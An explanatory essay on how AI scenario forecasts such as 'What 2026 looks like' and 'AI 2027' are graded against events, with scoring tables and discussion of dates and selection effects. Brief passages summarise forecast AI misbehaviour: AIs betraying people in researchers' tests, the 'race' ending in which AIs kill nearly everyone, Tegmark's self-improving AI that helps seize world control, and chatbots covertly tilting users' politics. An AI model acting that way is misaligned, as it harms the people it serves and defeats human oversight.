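# What the record of earlier AI scenarios implies for trusting current AI narratives

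## What a scenario forecast is and how one is graded

A scenario forecast, or narrative forecast, is a story of future events, with dates, that its author offers as a serious guess at what will happen. Several writers on artificial intelligence have written such forecasts since 2021. Their stories describe, year by year, what the best AI systems can do, what they cost to build, who uses them, and how companies and governments react. The older stories cover years that have now passed, so anyone can compare them with what happened. People who disagree about AI's future use that comparison to argue over how seriously to take the newer stories.

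Unlike a scenario, most forecasts put a probability on one question with a deadline, such as a 70% chance that a certain law passes by December. They are usually graded with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). The 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the law passes and 0.49 if it fails. Lower is better, and a forecaster's average over a few hundred questions gives a fair idea of their skill. A scenario contains dozens of statements, and most of them carry no probability, so they can't be scored this way. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of two of the best-known AI scenarios, says he sees stories as a complement to this kind of forecasting. He also concedes that a full story is far less likely to come true throughout than a few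 targeted claims are.

Companies and governments also write scenarios, but usually to test strategies rather than to forecast. Convergence Analysis' *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* defines scenario planning as a group of methods for evaluating strategies when the future is very uncertain. An oil company's planners might describe one future with cheap oil and another with expensive oil, then ask whether the same investment would make sense in both. Neither future has to be the most likely one. CFG, a European think tank, likewise chose its AI scenarios for their relevance to policymakers' decisions.

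Cautionary tales make even less of a claim to accuracy. An article in the Big Issue recalls that Isaac Asimov, who claimed no gift for prediction, once wrote a story in which no one would ever climb Everest. It was published seven months after Hillary and Tenzing reached the summit. The error shouldn't count much against Asimov, because he had not offered the story as a forecast.

### The texts

Three works come up repeatedly. The oldest is Kokotajlo's (2021) *What 2026 looks like*, which he posted on 6 August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. He was then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, and wrote it for a workshop on short fictional histories of AI. It covers 2022 to 2026, but he later explained that AI systems take over in his unfinished draft for 2027.

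*Situational Awareness* is a 165-page series of essays from June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do any intellectual work a person can) by 2027, along with computing clusters that cost a trillion dollars. Later evaluations, such as *How did Leo do?* on the Effective Altruism Forum, treat it as a set of forecasts, though it is more an argument from trends than a story.

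The newest scenario forecast is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo founded. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates programming in early 2027. Its AI systems then speed up AI research, and within about a year they far exceed the best humans at every mental task. Near the end, the story splits into a "race" branch, in which the AIs eventually kill nearly everyone, and a "slowdown" branch, in which humans keep control.

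### Writing one year at a time

In 2021, Kokotajlo's method was to write a history of 2022, treat it as if it had happened, write a history of what would follow in 2023, and so on. He complained that in ordinary stories, writers start from an ending and arrange events to reach it.

One thread of *What 2026 looks like* illustrates the method, in which each chapter depends on the one before. In the 2022 chapter, companies turn large text-predicting models into chatbots, and programmers begin to link several calls to a model into what Kokotajlo called "bureaucracies". These developments attract money and hype in 2023, but most of the new apps don't work. Some start working in 2024, just as the hype fades. By 2025 it is fashionable to let bureaucracies run longer before they answer, and in 2026 useful AI assistants arrive.

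*AI 2027* used much the same method with shorter periods. The first section ran to mid-2025, and further sections followed until the scenario reached an ending. That draft was then scrapped and the process repeated. The hopeful branch was added later. *AI 2027* also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the parts of companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 readers.

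Writing a scenario forces an author to ask what would happen next, and Kokotajlo found that it made it "painfully obvious" how little he knew. In several places he kept a development that seemed implausible because he couldn't think of a better one. A mistake in the 2023 chapter also becomes a premise of the 2024 chapter, so the claims in a story tend to be right or wrong together. Thirty correct claims from one story are therefore weaker evidence of skill than thirty correct answers to unrelated questions.

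Choosing the most likely event at every step also produces a scenario with too few surprises. Eli Lifland, one of the *AI 2027* team, gave an example in his interview with Filan, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. Suppose some wild event has a 3% chance of happening each month. The best guess for any single month is that it doesn't happen, so an author who always picks the best guess never includes it. Yet if the months are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. Lifland's team tried to correct for this by including some surprises, and he now suspects they included too few.

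### From story to score

A grader starts by pulling separate claims out of the scenario. In the clearest worked example, *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, Spicer (2025) went through the chapters for 2022 to 2024 and noted everything he could reasonably state as a meaningful prediction.

The grader next rewords the scenario's sentences as claims to be graded. Scenarios contain many sentences such as "The hype is building", which Spicer reworded as the claim that in 2022 the hype is building. This adds a date but no measure of hype, and he did not try to put a number on every claim. Even the dates can be disputed. On the AI Futures Project's blog, an *AI 2027* author objected to a claim that the scenario predicted continual learning (AI that goes on learning after its release) by the end of 2025, because the story places it in early 2027.

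Spicer then gave each claim two marks. Correctness runs from 0 to 2: 0 for unambiguously wrong, 1 for ambiguous or a near miss, 2 for unambiguously right. Difficulty runs from 1 to 5 and measures how hard the claim was to foresee at the time of writing:

- 1: already generally known
- 2: expert consensus
- 3: speculative but on trend
- 4: above trend, or oddly detailed
- 5: prescient, with no trend to go on

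The scale comes from Arb Research, a consultancy that used it to grade old predictions by Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the foundation Open Philanthropy, commissioned that work and discussed it in *The track record of futurists seems fine* (2022). Spicer multiplied the two marks to get what he called a smartness score, from 0 to 10, then averaged both correctness and smartness over all the claims. He found more than half of the 2021 scenario's claims up to 2024 fully correct.

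An invented example shows how much discretion the grader has. Suppose a scenario from 2021 contains the sentence "In 2024 most big hospitals let an AI write up the doctors' notes, and nobody checks them." The grader might reword the first half as "by the end of 2024, more than half of hospitals with over 400 beds use AI to draft clinical notes". If the true share turns out to be 45%, that is a near miss, so correctness is 1. Dictation software already existed in 2021 and was improving, so difficulty is perhaps 3, and the product is 3. If doctors do check the notes, the second half gets 0 for correctness, so its product is 0 even with a difficulty of 4.

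Another grader could treat the whole sentence as one partly right claim and score it 1 for correctness and 4 for difficulty. A third could find an extra claim, that some big hospitals use AI for notes at all, and mark that claim fully right with a difficulty of 2.

| How the grader divides the sentence | Marks (correctness × difficulty) | Average correctness | Average product |
|---|---|---|---|
| One claim | 1 × 4 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
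| Two claims | 1 × 3, 0 × 4 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Three claims | 2 × 2, 1 × 3, 0 × 4 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

The prediction and the outcome are the same in every row. The same problem arises with real texts. One sentence in the 2021 scenario predicts four things about the biggest models in 2023: their size, cost, training time and share of the chip supply. Spicer complained that a language model he was testing as a grader had merged several of these predictions into one. The model also found two valid claims that he had missed.

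In a separate test for *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer used a language model to extract and score the predictions in one newspaper article by Asimov. Arb's people had found 14 predictions and the model found 15. Only 10 appeared in both lists, and 7 of those got the same score. Spicer guessed that the lists differed partly because the model had grouped related predictions about space. On repeated runs, the model extracted between 12 and 17 predictions.

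A forecaster's score also depends on how much credit partial hits get. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own one-year forecasts, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its success rate is 48% if partial hits count for nothing and 57% if each counts as half a hit.

The smartness score also favours bold writers. A wrong claim scores 0 however wild it was, while a near miss on a very hard claim scores 5, more than the 4 for a fully correct statement of expert consensus. A claim too vague to judge is marked "ambiguous" and gets 1 for correctness, the same as a precise claim that almost came true.

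The difficulty mark is probably the most subjective part of the procedure, because the grader has to judge how surprising a claim would have looked years ago while already knowing the outcome. Spicer spent about an hour on his marks and relied mostly on intuition. Karnofsky disagreed with at least one of the difficulty marks in the Arb data, and he saw no clear benchmark for a good hit rate. Average correctness means little without some view of difficulty, since a hit rate of 60% is poor on easy claims and extraordinary on hard ones.

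Some graders measure how fast real progress has been relative to the scenario, instead of using the scale. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) used this method and put progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace.

### Which date is the forecast?

Many arguments over these scenarios are about a date, which is easy to misread because it can be either a modal year or a median. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* defines the modal year as the single year in which a milestone is most likely to arrive, and the median as the date by which there is a 50% chance that it has arrived.

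Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, and spreads the remaining 43% thinly over later years and "never". Her modal year is 2027, even though she thinks there is an 80% chance that AGI won't arrive that year. Her median is 2030, when the running total first passes 50%. For AI milestones, the mode usually comes before the median because a breakthrough can't arrive before today but can be decades away.

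When *AI 2027* came out, 2027 was roughly its authors' mode for AGI, the single year they thought most likely. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 when drafting began, but Lifland told Filan that moving the story's dates would have taken a great deal of work. Newspapers later compared the old mode with the authors' new medians and so overstated the delay. As of January 2026, Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to December 2030.

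Writing year by year can make the forecast dates even earlier. Say a milestone needs five steps in a row, and each has a 60% chance of taking 6 months and a 40% chance of taking 18. A scenario that gives every step its most likely length, 6 months, reaches the milestone in two and a half years. But the chance that all five steps go that quickly is only about 8%. Four and a half years is both the median and the most likely total. These figures are made up, but the effect appears whenever steps can overrun by more than they can finish early.

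### What it would mean to trust a story

Spicer was surprised to find so much of the 2021 scenario correct, because he took Kokotajlo to be offering it as only one way things might turn out. An author who makes only that claim is very hard to mark wrong. If the scenario has a chip shortage easing in 2024 and it doesn't ease, events could still have gone that way. A forecaster who says 70% is just as hard to mark wrong on a single question, but a few hundred questions would show whether the probabilities were accurate, and scenario writers don't publish a few hundred scenarios. *AI 2027* describes itself as one of many possible futures, and its two endings make it even harder to refute cleanly.

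Scenario authors also make claims about accuracy that can fail, if only by comparison with what other people wrote at the time. Kokotajlo called his 2021 story as realistic as he could manage, said he knew of no comparably detailed alternative that was clearly more plausible, and challenged critics to produce a better one that they had written in 2021. *AI 2027* gives predictive accuracy as its goal. A grader can also leave less room for excuses by stating in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, as *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) does.

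It is less clear what a good grade would justify believing, because "trusting" a scenario can mean at least three things. One is believing its dates, which for *AI 2027* would mean having more confidence in 2027 than its authors had.

A reader might instead believe the order of events and the mechanism that drives them, but expect the dates to be off. The 2021 scenario put the American–Chinese fight over chip exports in 2024, and Collier notes that it came in 2022. This error misled readers who trusted the date but not those who trusted only the mechanism. A predicted event can also arrive on time for reasons the author never considered.

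Or a reader might think the story is worth preparing for. This requires only that something like it is likely and serious enough to justify the effort. *AI 2027* compares this to American military exercises about Taiwan. A 10% chance of disaster can justify a lot of preparation, and the preparation would not have been foolish just because the disaster didn't happen. Critics of scenario forecasts, some of whom are quoted in the newsletter jasmi.news, worry that readers who start with this modest kind of trust will drift into the stronger kinds. They argue that a vivid story with dates creates an illusion of certainty and makes the outcome look inevitable when people could still change it.

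## How the 2021 scenario "What 2026 Looks Like" scored

Spicer published *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* in February 2025, after the years covered by the first three chapters of Kokotajlo's scenario had ended. The table gives his counts for each chapter. The bottom row and last two columns are calculated from those counts.

| Chapter | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong | All claims | Share fully right | Mean correctness (0 to 2) |
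|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 78% | 1.67 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 50% | 1.40 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 44% | 1.13 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 | 35 | 54% | 1.34 |

Just over half of the claims were fully right and a fifth were wrong. Spicer's printed totals are slightly different, with 8 partial and 6 wrong claims, although his yearly rows add up to 9 and 7. He put mean correctness at 1.43. He changed several marks after sharing a first version, so the rows and the average may come from different versions. Either way, the average is well above the 0.82 that Asimov got on the same scale for predictions about a much more distant future, so the difference matters little.

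Spicer's average smartness score was 3.37. Dividing that by 1.43 gives about 2.4, the average difficulty of the claims, weighted by how right each one was. On the 1 to 5 difficulty scale, that is between expert consensus and a speculative claim that is still on trend, so Kokotajlo earned many of his marks on fairly easy claims. Every claim Spicer marked wrong had a difficulty of at least 3.

Some of the correct predictions were also hard to make. Spicer was most impressed by the predictions that revenue in 2023 would recoup training costs within a year or so, that companies wouldn't train anything substantially bigger in 2024, and that the largest training run would by then use about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

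The share of fully right claims fell every year, as Spicer expected, but there were so few claims that chance could explain the fall. The 2022 and 2024 chapters made 25 claims, of which 14 were fully right. If those 14 had been distributed at random among the 25, 2022 would have had seven or more of them about 11% of the time. If partly right claims also count as successes, the share barely changed from 2022 (89%) to 2023 (90%), then fell to 69% in 2024.

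The subject of Kokotajlo's predictions may have affected their accuracy as much as how far ahead he was predicting. His 2022 chapter is almost entirely about models, chatbots and the software around them. In the 2024 chapter he turned to chip factories, trade policy, propaganda and censorship, and made several of his worst errors on those subjects. Some of his technical claims for 2025 were more accurate, even though 2025 was a year further off.

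### One grader and one interview

Spicer produced these marks alone in about an hour, then revised some of them after comments from Eli Lifland. He doesn't say whether the revisions raised or lowered the average. Lifland had not reviewed every claim carefully and doesn't endorse all the scores. He was also not a neutral reader, since he and Kokotajlo published *AI 2027* with their team less than six weeks later. Spicer works at Sage, the organisation behind the website AI Digest. Lifland co-founded AI Digest and advises it, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, another member of the *AI 2027* team.

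Spicer also tested OpenAI's o3-mini as a grader on claims from the 2022 and 2023 chapters. Its correctness marks differed from his by 0.75 on average, which is a lot on a scale from 0 to 2. The model couldn't search the web, and Spicer thought it often lacked information that a search might have found. The gap is therefore weak evidence against his marks, but it doesn't show whether a second competent person would agree with them.

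People disagreed about some of the individual claims. Spicer listed the prediction that there would be no bigger models in 2024 among the scenario's best. Collier judged it wrong because companies did train some bigger models that year, and Kokotajlo accepted her verdict. Spicer also thought the claim that hype would begin to fade in 2024 was one of the worst, but a commenter replied that it seemed completely right. If a stricter grader downgraded three of the 19 fully right claims, the hit rate would drop from 54% to 46%.

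Kokotajlo himself is the main source on how the 2025 and 2026 chapters scored. He went through them with Collier when much of 2026 was still to come. Nobody seems to have graded those chapters independently and in full. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) sorted claims from the whole scenario into hits and misses, but relied on Spicer's grading and the Collier interview.

Kokotajlo was fairly hard on himself in the interview and conceded several errors, but an interview covers only the claims that someone brings up. For example, neither he nor Collier mentioned his prediction that a model that would have cost a billion dollars to train in 2020 would cost ten million by 2025, even though it included a number and a date.

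### Chatbots, notes to self and bureaucracies

The most famous correct predictions in *What 2026 looks like* are the technical steps from text predictors to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. In 2021 the best-known language model, GPT-3, only continued whatever text a user typed. According to Astral Codex Ten, only researchers and a few hobbyists had ever talked to an AI. Kokotajlo wrote that by 2022 companies would be training such models to answer questions or "produce engaging conversation as a chatbot". He expected people to enjoy the chatbots and pay for them, while intellectuals called them shallow. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

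Kokotajlo got the year right but slightly overestimated the models' quality. When a reader objected that GPT-3 was not yet "obsolete", as the 2022 chapter had said it would be, he admitted that he had expected the models publicly available in December 2022 to be somewhat better than they were.

He also foresaw that developers would let a model write "notes-to-self" to work towards an answer in many small steps, which researchers now call chain of thought. Nardo rightly lists this as a hit, but he underestimated how well it would work by 2024. In the 2024 chapter, the method "doesn't work nearly as well as hoped" because the models get distracted and end up writing gibberish. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, which was much better at mathematics and programming than OpenAI's earlier models.

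Kokotajlo's example of a "bureaucracy", or set of linked calls to a model, was a shopping assistant. The user types "Buy me a USB stick", and the main program passes the order to a "smart buyer" component, which compares prices and reviews and makes the purchase. Developers now build such systems and call them agent frameworks. Collier asked Kokotajlo whether anyone was already working on them in 2021, and he said he didn't remember. If someone was, the prediction described existing work and deserves a low mark for difficulty.

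The later dates in this sequence were good. Kokotajlo wrote that by 2025 bigger models would no longer be "cool" and developers would be making models run longer before answering. This fairly describes the reasoning models that companies released that year. Working AI assistants arrive in his 2026 chapter, and both he and Collier count that as a hit. He says he ordered the events by asking what the obvious next step after each technology would be, and that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

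His figures for model size are harder to score because they don't fit together well. In the scenario, the largest models have about half a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in 2023, and nothing substantially bigger appears in 2024, yet by 2025 models are "trillions of parameters big". A generous grader could pick whichever figure came closest.

The figure for computing power is much easier to check. Spicer at first compared the scenario's 5 × 10²⁵ operations with a model that had used less than a tenth as many. A commenter then pointed him to Grok-2, from Elon Musk's company xAI, which had used about 3 × 10²⁵. Another reader had noticed in June 2024 that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, had a central estimate of 5 × 10²⁵ for the largest training run so far, exactly the figure the scenario had given three years earlier.

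Kokotajlo also foresaw some of the work of AI safety researchers. In his 2025 chapter, they set up situations in which an AI could seemingly gain by betraying people. Some AIs do betray people, but few observers are shocked, because other researchers can contrive situations in which the same AIs behave quite differently. Collier said there had been plenty of this in 2025. The chapter also made a smaller prediction, that a popular post on LessWrong, the forum where Kokotajlo published the scenario, would turn out to be mostly written by an AI. That prediction failed, as neither he nor Collier could remember such a post.

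### Agents that learn from games

In the scenario, good AI agents come from training on games. The breakthrough of 2025 is an AI that plays Diplomacy as well as human experts. Diplomacy is a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often betray them, so it requires conversation and planning. Developers build the AI by combining a language model with the trial-and-error training that produced the game-playing AIs of the 2010s. They then use the same technique on more games, and by 2026 they have general assistants.

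Meta's Diplomacy program, Cicero, arrived in 2022, three years earlier than the scenario predicted. It played 40 anonymous games in an online league and finished in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game. Kokotajlo told Collier that the anonymity was "kind of cheating". As he remembers it, Meta didn't tell the other players about the AI because they might have tricked it into giving up its resources.

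Developers did combine language models with trial-and-error training, as Kokotajlo had expected, but the assistants came from training on mathematics, programming and web research, not from Cicero. He calls the route he predicted "totally wrong". On this point, readers would have done better to trust the scenario's dates than its account of how the assistants would be developed.

He had also imagined that by 2026 people would chat with a custom AI character while it played video games with them, and that a new version would learn more games each month. He now thinks he should have roughly estimated the costs and revenue. Processing the constant stream of images from a video game is very expensive, and a ChatGPT that could play Minecraft wouldn't earn OpenAI much more. The models were not especially good at games either. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7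 beat Pokémon Red for the first time in May 2026, after about 112,000 steps.

### Revenue, users and the economy

Everyone who has scored Kokotajlo's claim that revenue in 2023 would be "high enough to recoup training costs within a year or so" counts it as correct. Collier notes that OpenAI's annualized revenue passed $2 billion at the end of that year. She and Nardo both describe the training runs as costing $100 million or more, which is a little generous, since Kokotajlo had written "hundreds of millions of dollars". OpenAI's revenue was large enough to cover either figure. However, the claim was only about training costs, and a company can recoup those and still lose money.

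Kokotajlo underestimated how many people would use chatbots. In the 2024 chapter, growth has slowed and the people who enjoy chatbots are "mostly captured already". Spicer thought this was one of the two claims furthest from the truth. In the 2026 chapter, hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots regularly, but Kokotajlo says the real number is already in the billions.

Two of Kokotajlo's predictions were negative. In the 2023 chapter, self-driving cars and drone delivery "don't seem to be happening anytime soon", and in the 2026 chapter, AI products have not yet accelerated world GDP growth. He cited both when Collier suggested that people who are optimistic about AI expect too much too soon.

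The GDP claim has held up so far, since the world economy grew by a little over 3% in both 2024 and 2025, about as fast as before. The claim was also easy to get right, because new technologies rarely measurably affect world growth within a few years.

The self-driving claim is more doubtful than Kokotajlo made it sound. Waymo was already selling driverless taxi rides in Phoenix in 2020, and in several large American cities by 2025. Most people in the world still can't take a driverless taxi, so "not anytime soon" was defensible as a description of 2023, but a strict grader could mark it wrong for being too pessimistic.

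### Chip factories and export controls

In the 2024 chapter, the chip shortage starts to ease because the industry has had time to build "lots of new fabs", or chip factories. The shortage actually got worse, and Collier mentions high-bandwidth memory, the very fast memory that AI chips need, as a particular problem. Using a list on Wikipedia, Spicer found that seven new factories had opened between 2022 and 2024. Only three seemed capable of making chips relevant to AI, and none could make the most advanced ones.

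Kokotajlo agrees that he overestimated how quickly companies could build factories and how much AI would help design chips. He adds that he gave too few numbers for these claims for anyone to judge how wrong he was. In the scenario, a new chip shortage begins in 2026. Chips were scarce when he spoke to Collier that year, but the old shortage had never ended, so it would be odd to credit him with predicting a new one.

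Collier asked whether this fit a pattern in which forecasters get the software right but forget how slowly anything gets built. Kokotajlo used to believe that and now calls it a myth. He pointed out that people had taken up AI faster than he predicted, and that he had never forecast humanoid robots everywhere. Collier replied that her question was about physical things, not about how many people use AI. The scenario can't settle their disagreement, because it includes almost no big construction projects other than chip factories.

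Kokotajlo did better on government policy. He wrote that in 2024 China and the USA would be "in a full-on chip battle now, with export controls and tariffs". The United States restricted chip exports to China in October 2022, and Astral Codex Ten lists the date as an error, but the two countries were still fighting over chips in 2024. Whether the prediction was fully right or two years late depends on whether it is graded on conditions in 2024 or on when the battle began. Either way, he described the policy more than a year before it happened.

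### Propaganda and separate internets

The least successful part of *What 2026 Looks Like*, and one of the longest, is its account of AI propaganda and persuasion. In the 2024 chapter, Russia and others use language models to produce online propaganda cheaply. Political campaigns train models to write whatever moves people towards a chosen opinion, and they measure the effect with random polls. Social networks adjust their recommendations to nudge users away from hate speech, and chatbots get rewards for persuading people to hold "better views".

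"What 2026 Looks Like" describes an internet split by 2026 into four territories, controlled by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Putin. In the scenario, Mormons have built a "Christian Coalition" internet with its own email program, social network and payment system, and American politics is so bad that people call it a miracle there has been no civil war. Kokotajlo also assumed that Kamala Harris would win the 2024 election, which she lost.

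Astral Codex Ten wrote in 2025 that the rise in AI propaganda had "failed to materialize". Kokotajlo judged that there had been some, but much less than he had feared. The separate internets didn't appear either. Elon Musk bought Twitter (now X) and moved it to the right, but many left-wing users stayed. Kokotajlo said he would have counted the prediction as correct if the split between X and its rival Bluesky had gone further. Collier objected that in the scenario AI drives people apart, which basically hadn't happened. When she brought up existing partisan networks, such as Truth Social, Kokotajlo granted that AI hadn't been needed to create them.

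Kokotajlo used to say this part went badly wrong because governments, companies and campaigns had been slower to use AI for propaganda than he expected, but he is no longer sure they were. He also thinks he extended a trend that then reversed. In 2021, many technology companies seemed to him to be openly on the left and using their moderation decisions to influence debate. He assumed they would continue with better tools, and that conservatives would leave and build their own. Instead, some companies became more neutral and others supported Donald Trump.

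At least one reader of the original post spotted this weakness without hindsight, warning Kokotajlo that culture changes more slowly than the scenario assumed and that an internet divided into territories sounded like a longer-term development. Kokotajlo conceded that a complete right-wing internet by about 2024 was probably too bold.

Kokotajlo's main reply is that the propaganda may exist but outsiders may be unable to see it. The people who run networks of fake accounts know how well those networks work, and they don't publish papers about it. An AI company that wanted to shift its users' politics would tilt its chatbot's answers so slightly that they looked normal, and outsiders could find the tilt only by measuring its effect on users. He told Collier that the effect might be exactly as big as he had predicted, or so small that it hardly matters.

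Collier doubted that a hidden tilt would be easy to achieve. Chatbots from different companies, including Chinese ones, give similar answers on many controversial questions, apparently because their developers train them on similar text. Attempts to give Grok different politics have had limited success. Kokotajlo does not believe that companies are building in such a tilt now. Nobody has blown the whistle, and companies seem to want to stay on good terms with both parties. They would also have to measure whether a user's opinions had changed before they could train a model to change them. He concluded that he was "probably just wrong about this overall", though he remained uncertain.

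The reply has some merit for the claims about hidden persuasion, which nobody has measured well, so a grader can reasonably mark them as ambiguous. But the claims about the internet dividing are wrong. Everyone would have noticed if hundreds of millions of people had moved to rival sets of websites, email programs and payment systems.

One odd social claim did better. Kokotajlo wrote that by 2026 people would constantly ask chatbots about their feelings, and that companies would adjust the training to control the answers. Some companies would try to stop chatbots from saying they had feelings, but users would find those chatbots boring, and the market would push companies towards something more interesting. In October 2023 he withdrew the last prediction because he had come to think that a few large companies could resist pressure from their customers.

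By 2026 Kokotajlo's first version looked closer to the truth. Early chatbots did tend to recite that they had no feelings, but that didn't last. Anthropic has since published a long "constitution" that describes the character it wants its model Claude to have and doesn't require Claude to deny having feelings. But Collier thinks Anthropic did this out of conviction rather than to please customers, and Kokotajlo accepts that he probably gave market forces too much weight. Chatbots in general also haven't begun to complain that the system is rigged against them, as they do in the scenario. Kokotajlo calls the prediction partly right and partly wrong.

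### Technical claims against social ones

Spicer's impression from skimming the claims was that specific technical ones were more accurate than those about society, but he didn't count them by type. Nardo argues the same, listing hits that are mostly technical and misses that are mostly political or cultural. Nardo's reasoning is that forecasters can extend a steady trend in computing, but the same methods fail or give the wrong answer in politics.

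Nardo's list makes the comparison look clearer than it is. It omits the export controls, a successful political prediction, and the games and chip factories, which were failed predictions about technology and industry. The four misses it includes are AI propaganda, ideological internets, censorship that sorts people into bubbles, and persuasion. These are parts of one story in the scenario, so they were likely to fail together and shouldn't count as four separate failures.

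Even so, the technical claims come out ahead when the claims are sorted more finely:

| Kind of claim | How it did | Direction of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Technical steps | Mostly right | Slightly too fast for 2022, too slow for 2024 |
| Revenue and users | Mostly right | Too slow |
| Government | Right policy, doubtful date | Up to two years too slow |
| Route to agents | Mostly wrong | Diplomacy three years too slow, AI game companions too fast |
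| Chip supply | Wrong | Too fast |
| Propaganda and separate internets | Mostly wrong | Too fast |

Kokotajlo did best on what AI developers would build next and whether people would pay for it. He did worst on propaganda, and nearly as badly on chip supply. Spicer thought the overall pace was about right but found the scenario "under-optimistic on capabilities", which fits the table. When Kokotajlo was wrong about AI itself, he had mostly predicted slower progress than occurred, whereas his errors about industry and society mostly came from expecting them to change around AI faster than they did.

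The distinction between technical and social claims may also be the wrong one. The scenario predicted that hundreds of millions of people would talk to chatbots, and that many would ask them about their feelings. These are social claims, and they did well, but they required only a product that people liked. For the separate internets to appear, technology companies, political movements and ordinary users all had to change their behaviour within about five years. A claim that depends on so many groups is riskier whatever its subject. But it is easy to draw such a distinction after seeing the results, and a single scenario can't show whether it would hold elsewhere.

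These scores don't cover the most dramatic part of Kokotajlo's forecast. In a later comment on *What 2026 looks like*, he said that his median date for AGI had been around 2029 when he wrote it, and that he expected the singularity, when AI transforms the world beyond recognition, between 2027 and 2029. He added the comment because he suspected that many readers who thought AGI and the singularity were decades away had found the scenario about right without noticing that it was leading up to them.

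## How other scenarios and long-range predictions from before 2022 fared

If Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario had been badly wrong, few people would still be reading it, and Spicer probably wouldn't have spent an hour grading it. This selection effect makes it less reliable as evidence about scenarios in general. Forecasts that come true get attention while similar ones that failed are forgotten, so a lucky forecast can look like a skilled one.

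Suppose 50 writers published AI scenarios in 2021, all of them guessing independently, and each had a 5% chance of a striking success. The chance of at least one striking success would be about 92% (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). People who later heard only about a successful scenario would be impressed, although its writer had only guessed.

Now suppose five of the 50 had a good method that gave each a 50% chance of success. The chance of at least one success would rise only from 92% to 99.7%, so one excellent scenario is very weak evidence that anyone's method works.

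A successful scenario is better evidence about the person who wrote it. In the second example, the five good forecasters produce 2.5 successes on average and the 45 guessers produce 2.25, so a writer who succeeded has about a 53% chance of being a good forecaster, up from 10% before the results came in.

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. With ten guessers instead of 50, the chance that at least one of them succeeds by luck is 40%, and with five it is 23%. Very few people seem to have published year-by-year AI stories as detailed as Kokotajlo's, which makes luck a less convincing explanation in his case, though he wasn't the only person writing stories about AI that summer.

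### The other stories from 2021

Kokotajlo's workshop was part of the *AI Vignettes Project* (2021), an effort by the research group AI Impacts to write concrete, plausible histories of AI development. The group wanted to know whether people could turn abstract views about AI into believable stories, especially views about how it might cause extinction or how humanity might stay safe. Writers would draft a story, then repeatedly ask for comments on its realism and revise it until the objections died down.

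Katja Grace and Kokotajlo organised the workshop, which took place online on 25 and 26 June 2021, some months after a smaller trial day. In their announcement, *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)*, they told participants that literary merit and realistic views about the future were not necessary, and linked to a random future generator to help them get started. Many of the stories were probably much rougher than Kokotajlo's. AI Impacts says it had no systematic method for choosing an unbiased selection of scenarios.

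In another vignette from 2021, Katja was roughly right about what AI could do by 2025 but wrong about the device that would deliver it. In the story, AI systems with "situational awareness" arrive in 2025 with Pepi, a hand-sized disk that its owner carries around. Pepi watches, listens and volunteers advice about which omelette to order or how to respond to a friend. The American start-up Humane released something similar in 2024, a small pin with a camera and a microphone, but it sold badly and the company shut the service down in February 2025. By then, phone apps could already discuss what the phone's camera saw.

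There is no well-known grading of the project's other stories. AI Impacts gives recommendation ratings in its collection *Fiction relevant to AI futurism* (2021), but it calls them very rough, and they combine realism with ease of reading and the usefulness of the intuitions a story evokes.

LessWrong votes show how unequal the attention was. Kokotajlo's scenario had 596 points on one copy of the workshop announcement, while another post that linked to the workshop had 155. Some of his votes presumably came after events had begun to prove him right. Until someone grades the neglected stories too, it will be hard to tell whether his was far more accurate than the rest or only somewhat better.

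### Five older narratives

Several longer and better-known AI narratives appeared between 2016 and 2021. None of the five discussed below has a well-known claim-by-claim grading, but their premises can be compared with events.

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson assumes that the first machines to match people at most jobs will be "ems", working copies of scanned human brains. Ems crowd into dense cities, most of them earn subsistence wages, and the economy doubles every month or so. Hanson expected this within roughly a century, so it is too early to judge his date. But his order of events already looks wrong, because language models can write software and hold conversations while nobody is close to emulating a human brain. Hanson had also argued that ordinary AI research would need two to four centuries to reach human level at the pace of recent decades, an estimate that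 now looks much too long.

The physicist Max Tegmark opens *Life 3.0* (2017) with a tale about the Omega Team, a secret group inside a company. The team's AI, Prometheus, is especially good at programming AI systems, so it can improve itself. It earns money from online piecework, then from films and inventions, and the team ends up controlling the world. Tegmark gave no dates and meant the tale as a thought experiment, so grading it strictly would be unfair. AI companies do now use their models to write much of their code. But they have developed those models in open competition, using enormous data centres and selling products to the public.

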